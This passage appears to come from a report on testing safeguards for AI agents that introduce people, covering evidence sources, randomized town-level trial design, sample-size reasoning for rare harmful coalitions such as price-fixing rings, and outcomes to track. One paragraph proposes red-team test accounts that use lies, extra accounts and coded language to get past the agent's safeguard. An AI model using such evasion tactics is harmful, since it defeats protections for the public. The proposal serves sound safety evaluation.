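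### Testing a safeguard on people

The share of the evidence that comes from people varies a good deal between safeguards, and none of the evidence comes from agents that make introductions.

| Safeguard | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Filters on who sees what | AI agents that handled invented people's data |
| Refusing some purposes | Competing AI agents |
| Screening | Records of real reports and referrals, with no comparison group |
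| Mixing circles | Experiments with people, and network models |
| Limits on numbers | Facebook's use of them, with no comparison group |
| Rules for minors | A court order that appears to be on hold |
| Audits, leniency and rewards | Real cartel cases, and simulated pricing programs |

Only mixing circles has evidence from experiments on people, and those tested meetings and friendships without any software that mixed the candidates.

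A trial of a safeguard needs two comparison groups, one that gets introductions without the safeguard and one that gets no introductions. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes a job recommendation experiment that had no group without recommendations. In 2022, researchers invited 102,314 French job seekers to take part and randomly assigned those who agreed to different recommendation methods. The experiment could show which method worked best, but not whether any of them worked better than no recommendations. Only about 19% of those invited enrolled, and they may differ from those who didn't.

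Platforms can run large trials with a comparison group. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a platform assigned 10% of its users to see more late-night reminder videos and changed nothing for the other 90%. Before comparing results, the researchers checked a sample of 200,000 users and found no significant differences between the groups in gender, type of city or earlier behaviour that could explain a later gap.

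An operator could run a similar trial by randomly assigning 300 towns to three equal groups. For six months, the agent would make introductions with the safeguard in the first group, without it in the second, and not at all in the third. After that, everyone could use the agent. Comparing the first two groups would show what the safeguard changes, and comparing each with the third would show whether the introductions help or harm people. Assigning whole towns would limit spillover between groups for local needs such as childcare, but not for rare-disease introductions.

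Harmful coalitions are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. If 1 introduction in 10,000 helped such a coalition, 100,000 introductions without the safeguard would include about 10 harmful ones. If the safeguard halved the rate, there would be about 5, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. To detect a halving reliably, the trial would need roughly half a million introductions in each set of towns, and somebody would have to recognise every harmful one.

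Researchers could use test accounts to measure part of the effect much more cheaply. With the operator's agreement, they could pose as price-fixers looking for partners and make 200 attempts with the safeguard and 200 without it. If 120 of the attempts without the safeguard reached another test account, and 60 of the attempts with it did, the safeguard would have halved their success rate. The result would depend on how inventive the researchers were, so they should try the lies, extra accounts and coded language that real users would try.

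For ordinary users, the trial should track:

- how many people met, and how many were still in touch a year later
- how many found what they wanted, such as childcare or a job, by any route
- complaints, blocks and reports to the police
- wrongly refused or delayed introductions, counted separately for minorities who volunteer that information
- the share of introductions between different circles, and the concentration of large groups
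- how many people left for another service.

The last item matters because a safeguard can seem to work when the people it was meant to stop have gone elsewhere. The researchers should also ask people in the towns without introductions whether they used a rival agent, because widespread use would make the three sets of towns look more alike than they should.

A trial that follows only users would miss the harm a coalition does to outsiders. For the gravel ring, researchers would have to check what each town paid per truckload, including towns where nobody had heard of the agent.
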